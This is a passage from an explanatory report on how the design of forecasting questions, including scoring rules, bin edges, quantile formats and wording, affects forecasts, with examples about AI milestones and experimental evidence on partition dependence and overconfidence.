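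The ordered rule is proper because the Brier score is proper. Honest probabilities give the best expected score at every edge, and therefore on average. If the bins are dates, each edge is a deadline, and the ordered score is the average Brier score on a deadline series.

### Scoring without bins

If the bins become narrower and narrower, the sum turns into an integral, the **continuous ranked probability score** or CRPS:

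∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gives to a value of x or less, and y is the actual value. The previous section's formula for scoring dates that have not come yet is this integral cut off at the last date.

The CRPS also equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast and y is the true result. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the result. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which is larger when the forecast is more spread out. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly between test scores of 50 and 70, and another between 40 and 80. If the result is 60, they score 1.7 and 3.3, so the narrower forecast does better. If the result is 75, they score 11.7 and 9.0, so the wider one does better. A forecaster who had put all their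 probability on 60 would score 15 in the second case, the size of the error.

The CRPS is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so for anything that grows by doubling, it can penalize the same proportional error more at larger values. If a confident forecast says AI systems will manage one-hour tasks and they actually manage two-hour tasks, the penalty is one hour. If the forecast is 8 hours and the answer is 16, the penalty is 8 hours, although both forecasts are off by one doubling. Scoring the logarithm of the task length makes the two penalties equal.

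The integral can also weight some values more than others, and the score remains proper. For example, if a company's safety rules require extra protections once a model scores above 70%, the people who run those protections might want a score that counts only errors in the probabilities for thresholds above 70%.

### Whether closeness should count

A and B tie again on the log score, at ln 0.1 = −2.30, because the score depends only on the probability of the correct bin. According to scoringrules, it is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome, or on the probability density there for a continuous forecast.

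The log score and the ordered rule can rank forecasters differently. Suppose a third forecaster, C, thinks a new training method will either work and take the best score past 70%, or fail and leave it below 40%. C gives the top bin 40% and the bottom bin 60%. A fourth, D, gives the top bin 30% and the bin just below it 70%. If the score comes in at 72%, C wins on the log score, −0.92 to −1.20, but D wins on the ordered rule, 0.33 to 0.72, even though D gave the correct bin a lower probability.

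Forecasters disagree about which is fairer. When Metaculus surveyed its users before revising its scores in 2023, many found it strange that the log score doesn't reward being close, while many others found distance-sensitive scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, like C's. Opinion was fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the log score, which is a bit simpler.

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2021) argues against the ranked probability score, which people often use for football because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In two simulation experiments, the log score outperformed both the ranked probability score and the Brier score. This suggests that ordered answers don't always need a score that rewards closeness. But the finding may not apply to milestone dates, because a football match has only three results, while a date forecast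 can be off by anything from a week to several decades.

The best scoring rule seems to depend on what the forecast is for. If the harm from a wrong forecast grows with the size of the error, as when someone plans a research program around a milestone's date, the ordered rule or the CRPS fits better. The log score is better for small chances of something drastic, such as a sudden jump in ability that only the top bin would capture. The ordered rule, like the Brier scores it is built from, barely distinguishes a 1% forecast of such a jump from a 0.1% one.

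### Where to put the edges

Whichever score the platform uses, the question writer has to decide where to divide the bins. If the bins are too wide, nearly all forecasters put nearly all their probability in the same one, and readers learn very little from the result. Foretell gave this as a main reason for moving away from bins.

Very narrow bins are also a problem, because filling in twenty probabilities is tedious and few people can say whether a particular one should be 3% or 5%. Such guesses matter under the log score. Suppose a forecaster has 40% to divide between two neighboring bins, splits it 25/15 instead of 20/20 for no good reason, and the outcome lands in the second bin. The log score is then −1.90 instead of −1.61. Under the ordered rule, the slip affects only one edge, and with ten bins it typically changes the score by about 0.01. IARPA's tournament used few bins. Of the 76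 questions that Merkle and Hartman analyzed, 21% had ordered answers, and none had more than five options.

For quantities that double, edges should usually double too. Suppose a forecaster's median for the longest task that AI systems can complete in a year's time is 16 hours, and the forecaster sees about a two-thirds chance that the answer will lie within one doubling either way. (The table assumes a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.)

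| Equal steps | Probability | Doubling steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 hours | 50% | Under 4 hours | 2% |
| 16 to under 32 | 34% | 4 to under 8 | 14% |
| 32 to under 48 | 10% | 8 to under 16 | 34% |
| 48 to under 64 | 3% | 16 to under 32 | 34% |
| 64 to under 80 | 1% | 32 to under 64 | 14% |
| 80 or more | 1% | 64 or more | 2% |

When the bins are equally wide, the first holds half the probability and does not distinguish stagnation at 3 hours from healthy growth to 15 hours. Three other bins together hold about 5%.

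Another approach is to take a preliminary forecast, perhaps from a trend line or a small poll, and place the edges so that each bin is about equally likely. For this forecaster, six such bins would have edges near 8, 12, 16, 22 and 31 hours. This gives the most detail where the answer will probably be. But everything from 31 hours up shares one bin, so a writer worried about a surprising leap should add an edge at 64 hours.

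Equal-probability bins also make it easier to tell whether a forecaster has added information. On a question with N options, Metaculus' Baseline score compares each forecast with one that gives every option a probability of 1/N. If the options are "this year", "next year" and "later", anyone who notices that "later" covers far more time can easily beat that baseline. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2009) constructs proper scores that give more credit for probability placed near the correct bin and let the platform choose a more sensible baseline.

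Under the ordered rule, the edges also determine how much each error counts. With three edges between 60% and 70%, a mistake in that region counts three times as much as it would with one. An edge in a region that everyone rules out adds a score of about zero, which lowers the average. If the test question had a fifth bin for scores below 10%, and nobody put any probability there, A's score would improve from 0.61 to 0.46 and B's from 1.21 to 0.91, though neither forecast would be any better. Comparing scores across questions with different bins is therefore risky.

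Bins labeled "60–69%" and "70–79%" leave out a score of 69.5%. Wording such as "at least 60% but under 70%" closes that gap and makes clear that exactly 70% belongs in the next bin. GJ Open generally matches the precision of its thresholds to that of the source. Where it can't, it doesn't round, so 1.011 counts as more than 1.01. By that rule, a score of 69.96% is below 70% even if the developer's announcement says "70%". Unless a question says otherwise, GJ Open also uses the first released figure and ignores later revisions. When a source gives only the month or year of an event, Metaculus by default uses the middle of that period, so a milestone known only to have happened in January would be dated January 15.

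Some bins become impossible while the question is still open. For example, if someone publishes a score of 60% in March, the year's best score can no longer be below 55%. GJ Open leaves such bins open and expects forecasters to move their probability out of them. Those who don't will lose points for inattention, regardless of their views on AI.

### Ranges and open bounds

A platform that accepts a whole probability curve doesn't need edges between bins, but someone must still choose the ends of the range. Metaculus tells authors to choose a range that covers most possible outcomes, not just the most likely, but is no wider than necessary. It also tells them to leave a bound open if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside it.

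Metaculus once asked how high annualized core US inflation would go in 2021, with a range that ended at 6.5%. The actual figure was higher, and a closed upper bound would have forced forecasters to rule it out.

A question about a percentage score can safely have a closed upper bound at 100%, although errors in the test may make the highest attainable score lower. Task lengths, costs and dates have no natural upper limit, so questions about them need an open upper bound. A date question can have a closed lower bound at its opening date if only later events count.

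On Metaculus, a forecaster builds a curve from up to five bell-shaped components with adjustable weights, so even C's two-peaked forecast is possible. The Metaculus score is the natural logarithm of the curve's height at the actual value. With the range rescaled to a length of 1, a flat forecast has a height of 1 and scores zero. A forecast spread evenly over a fifth of the range has a height of 5 there, and scores ln 5 = 1.61 if the answer falls inside. To prevent infinite penalties, Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every forecast, so a miss scores ln 0.01 = −4.61. The penalty is the same whether the answer lies just outside the chosen fifth or at the other end of the range.

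Metaculus also limits the height to about 35, which is what a forecaster would get by spreading all their probability evenly over 1/35 of the range. On a date question that covers thirty years on an even scale, 1/35 of the range is about ten months. A forecaster who knows the month in which a laboratory will publish a result can't get full credit for it on such a question, which is one reason to avoid an overly wide range.

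For outcomes beyond an open bound, Metaculus scores only the total probability a forecaster placed there. This works well when that total is a few percent. But if most forecasters think the milestone will come after the last date, the date question is in effect a yes/no question about whether it will happen by then, and the question's author should have chosen a later bound.

### Asking for quantiles

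A question writer can also set the probabilities and ask forecasters for the corresponding values, called **quantiles**, instead of setting bins and asking for their probabilities. For example, forecasters might give the numbers that the outcome has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The 10% and 90% answers together form an 80% prediction interval. The writer doesn't have to choose bins, which avoids the risk that the choice will influence the forecasts.

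Many forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths came in this form. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the log score can't handle them because it needs a complete distribution. But there are proper scores for intervals. If the interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

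For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. A forecaster who says the longest task AI systems can complete will take between 5 and 20 hours gets a penalty of 15 if the answer is 12, and 15 + 10 × 4 = 55 if it is 24. A more cautious forecaster who says 4 to 30 hours gets a penalty of 26 in both cases.

This scoring method rewards honesty. Raising the upper end by an hour always loses the forecaster one point, but avoids losing ten if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%. A forecaster who wants the best expected score therefore stops at the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is what the question asked for. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

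*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* used the **weighted interval score**, which scores the median as well as the intervals. It multiplies the error of the median by ½ and each interval's penalty by α/2, adds these up, and divides by the number of intervals plus ½. If the forecaster who said 5 to 20 hours gave a median of 10 and the answer is 24, the score is (0.5 × 14 + 0.1 × 55)/1.5, or 8.3. With many intervals, the score approximates the CRPS, so it too gives credit for closeness. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, give the correct figures for an example with 11 intervals and an outcome of 190. The forecast whose quantiles were generally closer to the outcome scored 88.9, and the other scored 105.3.

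Quantiles are awkward for events that may never happen. Someone who sees only a 70% chance that AI will ever reach some milestone can give a median date but no date by which it is 90% likely. The question has to allow "never" as an answer or ask for the probability by several fixed dates. Fixed thresholds are also better when a decision depends on one of them, because a median and an interval give the chance of exceeding that threshold only if someone fills in the rest of the distribution.

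### Foretell's rolling multi-window format

Foretell's "rolling multi-window" format combined quantiles with a moving set of time windows. Foretell introduced it in 2021, together with the rolling yes/no questions described in the previous section. For example, forecasters estimated how much money US technology startups would raise in each of the next six half-years. When a half-year ended, Foretell closed it for forecasting and added a new one to the end of the series.

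Forecasters saw a chart with the six periods side by side and dragged three lines across it, one for the median and two for the ends of an 80% interval. Foretell treated an untouched period as "I don't know" and stored nothing for it. Foretell used this format partly because, in its experience, policymakers and analysts preferred a central estimate with an interval to a set of bins.

Foretell still used Brier scores for these forecasts, as it did for its other questions. Its system fitted a smooth curve called a skew normal distribution to each forecaster's three numbers, divided the curve into bins, and scored the bins. To get a crowd forecast, it combined everyone's binned probabilities and converted the result back into a median and an interval.

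Fitting a skew normal, a bell curve that leans to one side, can change the forecaster's numbers. In a skew normal, the distance from the median to the 90% point is at most about 1.77 times the distance from the median to the 10% point. A forecaster who says "10, give or take a factor of two" has a median of 10, a 10% point of 5 and a 90% point of 20, which gives a ratio of 2. No skew normal matches all three numbers. With the median and the 10% point kept, the 90% point is at most 18.8. With the median and the 90% point kept, the 10% point is at most 4.3.

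The curve also determines the probabilities beyond the interval, which the forecaster never stated. The version that keeps the 5 gives about a 1 in 14,000 chance of a value above 40. A forecaster who thinks in doublings and uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale would put that chance at about 1 in 190. This format would handle many AI quantities badly, because they grow by doubling and sudden leaps are among the outcomes people worry about most. Fitting the curve to the logarithms would have solved this particular problem.

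Three numbers also can't describe a forecast with two peaks. C could give a median and an interval for the test score, but the curve fitted to them would have a single peak and put much of its probability in the middle, where C doesn't expect the score to fall. Applying the interval score directly to the three numbers would at least avoid scoring C on probabilities that C never gave, but Foretell would then have had two kinds of score that it couldn't simply average.

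### Thresholds as bins

Prediction markets often use separate yes/no contracts to estimate a whole probability distribution. On Kalshi, traders can bet on whether the upper end of the US Federal Reserve's target range for interest rates will be above 4%, above 4.25% and so on after a particular meeting. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, show how to convert the contract prices into a probability for each bin. In July 2025, the contract for a rate above 4% after the December meeting last traded at $0.40, and the one for a rate above 4.25% at $0.22. The range normally moves in quarter points, so these prices imply a 60% chance of 4% or lower, an 18% chance of 4.25%, and a 22% chance of a higher rate.

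Contracts for extreme outcomes trade rarely, so their last prices may be days old and contradict newer ones. When a contract had no trades on a day, Diercks and colleagues carried over its last price. They then worked outward from the most likely outcome and adjusted any price that implied a negative probability. Prices can also differ from traders' beliefs, for example when someone pays extra for a contract that pays off in bad times.

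Subtraction makes small errors matter more. If each of the two prices is off by up to 2 cents, the 18% could be anything from 14% to 22%, and a bin with a true probability of 3% could appear to have a probability of zero. Prices also can't go below 1 cent, so a contract on an extreme AI result that trades at $0.01 might mean a chance of 1% or of one in a million.

A forecasting platform can use the same design by asking separately whether the best test score will be at least 40%, at least 55% and at least 70%. If the platform averages the three Brier scores, the result equals the ordered score from the start of this section. On Metaculus, each question in a group gets its own log score, and the sum of the penalties is called the ranked logarithmic score in scoringrules. A's total would be 2.76 and B's 4.83, but they would tie if Metaculus asked about the same four bins in one multiple-choice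 question. An author who wants Metaculus scores to reward probability placed near the correct bin can therefore ask about several thresholds.

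## Experiments on how the format changes the forecast

A scoring rule can reward people for reporting what they believe, but this assumes they already have a definite belief. People often work out a probability only when asked, and the layout and wording of the question influence their answer. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same uncertain event to different people in different ways.

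### Equal shares for every bin

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people who assign probabilities to a list of events lean toward giving each event the same probability. Their answers therefore depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called **partition dependence**. Fox and Clemen explain this bias by proposing that people start from an "ignorance prior" of 1/N for each of N events and then adjust too little for what they know.

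A simple version of this is a weighted average:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of the bins)

Suppose a forecaster believes an AI milestone has a 20% chance of happening before 2029, with an illustrative weight w of 30%.

| Bins offered | Share of bins before 2029 | Stated chance of "before 2029" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029; later | 1 of 2 | 29% |
| Each half of 2027; each half of 2028; later | 4 of 5 | 38% |
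| Before 2029; 2029; 2030; 2031; later | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The forecaster's belief is the same in every row. The last row gives the right answer only because the equal share happens to match that belief.

Wording can have this effect even when the question lists no bins. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) recruited 603 Americans online to repeat a set of experiments from 2003. Half of them estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes. The other half estimated the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions ask about the same event, but the median answer was 24% for the first and 15% for the second.

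| Event | Equal share in the many-outcome wording | Median, two-outcome wording | Median, many-outcome wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 1/7 | 24% | 15% |
| Sports item | 1/7 | 20% | 15% |
| Business item | 1/30 | 10% | 5% |
| Weather event covering five of seven days | 5/7 | 60% | 71% |
| A job candidate gets the offer | 1/10 | 70% | 50% |

The many-outcome wording raised the answers to the five-day item, so it doesn't simply make everything sound unlikely. In the job item, the gap was still 20 points after participants had read part of a letter of recommendation, so having some relevant information did not protect them from the effect of the wording.

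The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, when the samples were also much smaller. Of eleven comparisons with the original results, one matched in size, seven were weaker and three, including the business item, showed no clear effect. One of those three was the only item in which people made a choice instead of stating a probability. In 2003, 23% took a risky bet under the two-outcome wording and 11% did under the other wording. In the repeat, 21% and 24% did, respectively.

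Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the probability that each event would *not* happen. With one exception, the two answers added up to about 100% on average under both wordings. People can therefore give consistent answers and still be swayed by the format, so a platform can't detect partition dependence by looking for contradictions in one person's forecasts.

By the same logic, forecasters would probably give 2028 a higher probability when asked "Will an AI system pass this test in 2028?" than when asked "In which year will an AI system first pass this test?" with 2028 as one of ten options.

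### Splitting an outcome into its parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a related idea, **support theory**, in 1994. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support in a person's mind, s, and the judged probability of A against B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event into named parts, or "unpacking" it, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. People therefore tend to judge the parts as more likely in total than the whole. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the share of deaths due to natural causes at 58% on average, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

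Unpacking and partition dependence usually shift forecasts in the same direction. Suppose a question asks which company will be first to reach a milestone this year, with one bin for each of six companies and one for "nobody". The probabilities given to the six companies will probably add up to more than the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question, both because the company bins outnumber the "nobody" bin and because each name makes forecasters think of a specific way the milestone could be reached.

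Traders could profit from this error, so a market might correct it. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, using two experiments and two sets of existing market data. The Journalist's Resource gives the main figures in a summary with the same title.

In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, one group traded separate contracts for "20 to 23.9°C" and "above 24°C", at prices of 0.354 and 0.496, which total 0.85. The other group traded a single contract for everything above 20°C, at 0.707. On average, splitting an outcome in two raised its total price by 0.267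 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

These are large effects. Each group had three contracts, so splitting the warm outcome raised its share of the contracts from one third to two thirds. If prices added up to 1, the simple formula would predict a difference of w/3, where w is the weight on equal shares. The weather result then implies a weight of about 45%, and the financial result 80%.

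The second experiment was a game lasting several weeks, in which 456 players bet on basketball playoffs and the soccer World Cup. Even with more time and more news, the probabilities for split outcomes still added up to more than the probability of the combined outcome, by a median of 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in soccer.

The existing data came from 153 markets on economic statistics and from horse races. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, prices in the economic markets predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities for every bin, even though the traders included well-informed professionals at major financial institutions. In the racing data, which covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running. That fits the theory, because an equal share of the probability is larger when there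 are fewer horses. Nobody assigned the bins or fields at random, so this evidence is weaker than the experiments. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialized theory might explain any one of the four results, but argue that none explains them all.

### A range or a set of bins

Forecasters who give a range usually make it too narrow. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) proposed a method called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), which divides the whole range of possible answers into bins and has people spread 100% probability across them. They then compared the smallest set of neighboring bins that holds 90% of the probability, using a fraction of the last bin if necessary, with a 90% range that people state directly.

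| Participants | Quantity | Stated 90% ranges containing the answer | Ranges from bins containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 116 online workers | Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in Pittsburgh | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

If people were well calibrated, all these figures would be close to 90%. The bins brought the figures closer to that each time, mainly because people gave wider ranges. In the presidents experiment, the average range doubled from 18 to 36 years. The middle of the range was no nearer to the truth, so people had not become better at guessing the temperature.

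The Washington experiment also varied the bins. Participants saw a scale of either 100 or 200 degrees Fahrenheit, divided into 10 or 20 bins plus one at each end for extreme values. On average, people gave some probability to 6.4 bins when there were 20 and 4.2 when there were 10. Covering the same range would have taken twice as many bins, but they used only about 50% more, so their ranges became narrower. The length of the scale made no difference when the bins were the same size. With 10-degree bins, the average range was 33 or 34 degrees on both scales. Finer bins may therefore make forecasts look more certain, even though the forecasters know nothing more.

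In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) challenged the idea that bins make people less overconfident. They suspected that people put a few percent in bins they consider impossible because they think they are expected to, which would widen the calculated range without changing what they believe. To test this, they ran ten preregistered studies in which they asked participants for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the guess in the same way.

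In one study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at 60%. Fans who filled in answer bins gave estimates of that chance about 4 percentage points higher than fans who gave only a best guess. Two later studies on basketball found increases of just over 5 percentage points. Across nine studies, confidence was higher with bins in most of the 46 comparisons, and none of the few exceptions was statistically significant.

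Hu and Simmons also found support for their suspicion in the basketball studies, where some participants first ticked the ranges they thought possible and then assigned probabilities to the bins. More than 60% of them gave probability to ranges they had not ticked. Yet most people put the bulk of their probability close to their original guess, which seems to have convinced them that the guess was right.

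The two papers can be reconciled. Hu and Simmons mostly reproduced the wider ranges, so bins seem to produce distributions that contain the truth more often. This helps on a scored question whatever the reason, because putting 2% on a bin that the forecaster privately dismisses can prevent a very bad log score. But a wide distribution is poor evidence that the forecaster feels unsure, and someone who fills in the bins before making a decision may act with more confidence than they otherwise would. Hu and Simmons tested only lay people, and the increase in confidence shrank over successive predictions, so experienced forecasters might react differently.

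### Three months against six

How a question divides time can also mislead people. If an event has a 40% chance of happening in three months and the hazard stays the same, its chance over six months is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Many forecasters hardly adjust their probabilities for the longer window.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a test of this in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. Barbara Mellers asked members of the Good Judgment Project how likely Syria's Assad regime was to fall. Ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% within three months and 41% within six. Taken literally, these answers mean that a regime that survived the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. The project's most accurate forecasters, the "superforecasters", said 15% and 24%. If the risk were constant, a 15% chance over three months would become 28% over six,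 so they made most of the adjustment for the longer window. A somewhat lower risk in the later months could justify the remaining difference.

The hazard need not be constant, and one country is a narrow basis for a general rule. But there is no good reason to put nearly all the risk for Syria in the first three months just because the question mentioned three months. The hazard for an AI milestone often rises over time, so the correct adjustment for a longer window is usually larger. A forecaster who gives similar answers for six months and twelve months has probably judged how plausible the milestone sounds and paid little attention to the deadline.

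### AI researchers and the same milestone

The largest experiments on the wording of AI questions come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey, which randomly assigned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues to different versions of the questions.

For each milestone, half the respondents gave the probability that it would be feasible within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats produce three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each person's three points and averaged the distributions.

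The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% point was 17 years away when the question fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities. The format alone caused this difference, though the dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

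Partition dependence doesn't explain the difference between the formats well. The fixed years divide the future into four periods, and giving each an equal share of the probability would put the 50% point at 20 years, far short of 34. The treatment of "never" may contribute. Someone who doubts that the milestone will ever happen can give it a 60% chance of happening within 50 years, but the fixed-probability format makes them name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they gave the two formats equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate.

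An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. In every edition, forecasts for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, were decades later than those for high-level machine intelligence. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps earlier, because some tasks are not part of any job.

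| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth edition. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It excluded people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The gap is shrinking but is still more than 50 years.

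Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, partly because the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Only the task questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation questions, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Support theory suggests this could matter because picturing the hardest case makes "not yet" seem more likely.

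The earlier version of the paper adds two possible misreadings. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although they were asked to ignore this. The first possibility doesn't entirely fit the jobs they named as likely to be among the last to be automated, since the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. A future survey could separate these explanations by showing a random group the list of occupations before the question about tasks.

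Combining the answers also adds some uncertainty. In 2023, the 50% point for all occupations was 93 years away. Some respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years, so their contribution to this date was extrapolated from the fitted curve.

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much larger than the change that drew attention at the time, when the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That change is still informative because both surveys asked the question in the same two formats, and even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Comparing surveys that used different formats would be much less informative, since a forecaster could move from 2047 to 2116 by answering a different question about what sounds like the same future.

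Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which a change in wording shifted respondents' estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

### Contradictions in language models' forecasts

Researchers can test language models' forecasts more thoroughly than people's, because they can put the same question to a model hundreds of times in separate conversations, where earlier answers don't affect later ones.

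In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for answers that could not all be right, which requires no knowledge of the outcome. In one test, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to forecast sports records for a series of future years. A record can only stay the same or improve, but some of the model's forecasts got better and then worse. This is the same error as giving a milestone a lower probability of being reached by 2028 than by 2027.

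*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured contradictions between a model's forecasts by how much a trader could earn by betting against those forecasts. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once outcomes were known. Consistency could therefore give an early indication of forecast quality on AI questions that won't resolve for years.

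Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The checks can also miss the effects of wording. Ding and Feldman's participants were influenced by the wording even though their probabilities for "yes" and "no" added up correctly, and the same could be true of a model. To test for this, a researcher would have to give the model the same milestone with different bins in separate conversations and compare the totals. Averaging many answers to one version would not help, because every answer would contain the same bias.

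### Money, knowledge and practice

Money alone doesn't seem to remove the format effects found in the laboratory, where the participants were amateurs who may have had little reason to try hard. Partition dependence also appeared in betting markets, where some of the traders were professionals. Hu and Simmons also let the football fans bet a 20-cent bonus on their guesses. Those who had filled in bins were slightly more willing to bet than those who had only given a guess, though the difference could have been chance.

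Knowledge probably helps more. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of how people form probability judgments, offers an explanation: people imagine a limited number of possible outcomes and combine them with a default assumption that all the listed options are equally likely. The more outcomes they can imagine, the less the default affects their judgment.

Suppose the default counts as one imagined outcome per option. A novice imagines ten futures, one of which includes the milestone. The novice's answer is (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17%, with two options and (1 + 1)/(10 + 10), or 10%, with ten. An expert who imagines a hundred futures, ten of which include the milestone, answers 11% with two options and 10% with ten.

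Evidence that experience reduces these effects is mixed. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience, but they studied how people divide money and choose products, not forecasts. Ding and Feldman mention another study in which the grouping of job applicants affected whom experienced recruiters selected. The AI Impacts respondents knew far more about AI than the public does, yet their answers still differed by decades depending on how the question was asked. Expertise in a field does not necessarily include practice at turning that knowledge into probabilities.

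Practice may have helped the superforecasters with the Assad question, but the project had picked them for their accuracy, so they may have been better from the start. The evidence that a short exercise is enough is weaker. In the presidents experiment, people who had worked with bins first gave wider ranges when asked to state them directly, averaging 21 years instead of 16, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this carryover in a cleaner test.

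### Remedies

Some format changes have modest benefits. Haran and colleagues describe earlier research in which people gave somewhat better ranges when they stated the lower and upper ends separately. In another method, researchers show people a range, ask how likely it is to contain the answer, and widen or narrow it until they say 90%. This reduced overconfidence, but the improvement disappeared when people went back to stating ranges themselves.

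*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies of partition dependence in which people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. They could have expressed ignorance by giving a wide interval, but their answers still depended on the number of options.

A more promising approach is to ask about each deadline separately and subtract the answers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief about the options, much like the formula at the start of this section. Suppose a forecaster believes the chances are 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2028, and again gives equal shares, here 50% each for yes and no, a weight of 30%. The stated answers are 22% and 29%. Each includes 15 points from the equal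 shares, which cancel in the subtraction and leave 7 points for 2028, or 70% of the 10 points the forecaster believes. The probability of every period between two deadlines shrinks by the same factor, so the proportions among these periods match the forecaster's beliefs. The bias remains in the periods before the first deadline and after the last one, where there is no second answer to cancel it.

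This works only if the bias is the same for every deadline, which is less likely when a forecaster sees all the deadlines together and adjusts the answers to fit. A simpler safeguard is to give random groups different versions of the question, as AI Impacts did. In the table at the start of this section, the two sets of five bins produced answers of 38% and 20%. Their average, 29%, is still too high for someone who believes 20%, so averaging doesn't necessarily remove the bias. But publishing both numbers would at least show readers that the answer changed by 18 points depending on where the question writer put the bins.

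## What the records of platforms and markets show

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets have records of hundreds of thousands of questions, many with real money at stake. These records are larger and more realistic than most of the experiments in the last section, but they make it much harder to separate the effect of a question's format from the effect of its topic. Researchers assigned formats at random in the experiments, while question writers on a platform choose the topic, window and bins together. If forecasters do better on questions with long windows than on those with short ones, the reason could be the window or the kind of thing people ask about the distant future.

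### Accuracy at different distances

One would expect distant events to be harder to forecast. On PredictionBook, an informal site for hobbyists, the opposite seems to be true. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyzes 47,548 forecasts from the site and gives these Brier scores, which count only the "yes" answer:

| Time from forecast to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
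|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The blogger niplav found almost no relationship between a question's length and the accuracy of its forecasts on PredictionBook or Metaculus. But later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate than earlier ones.

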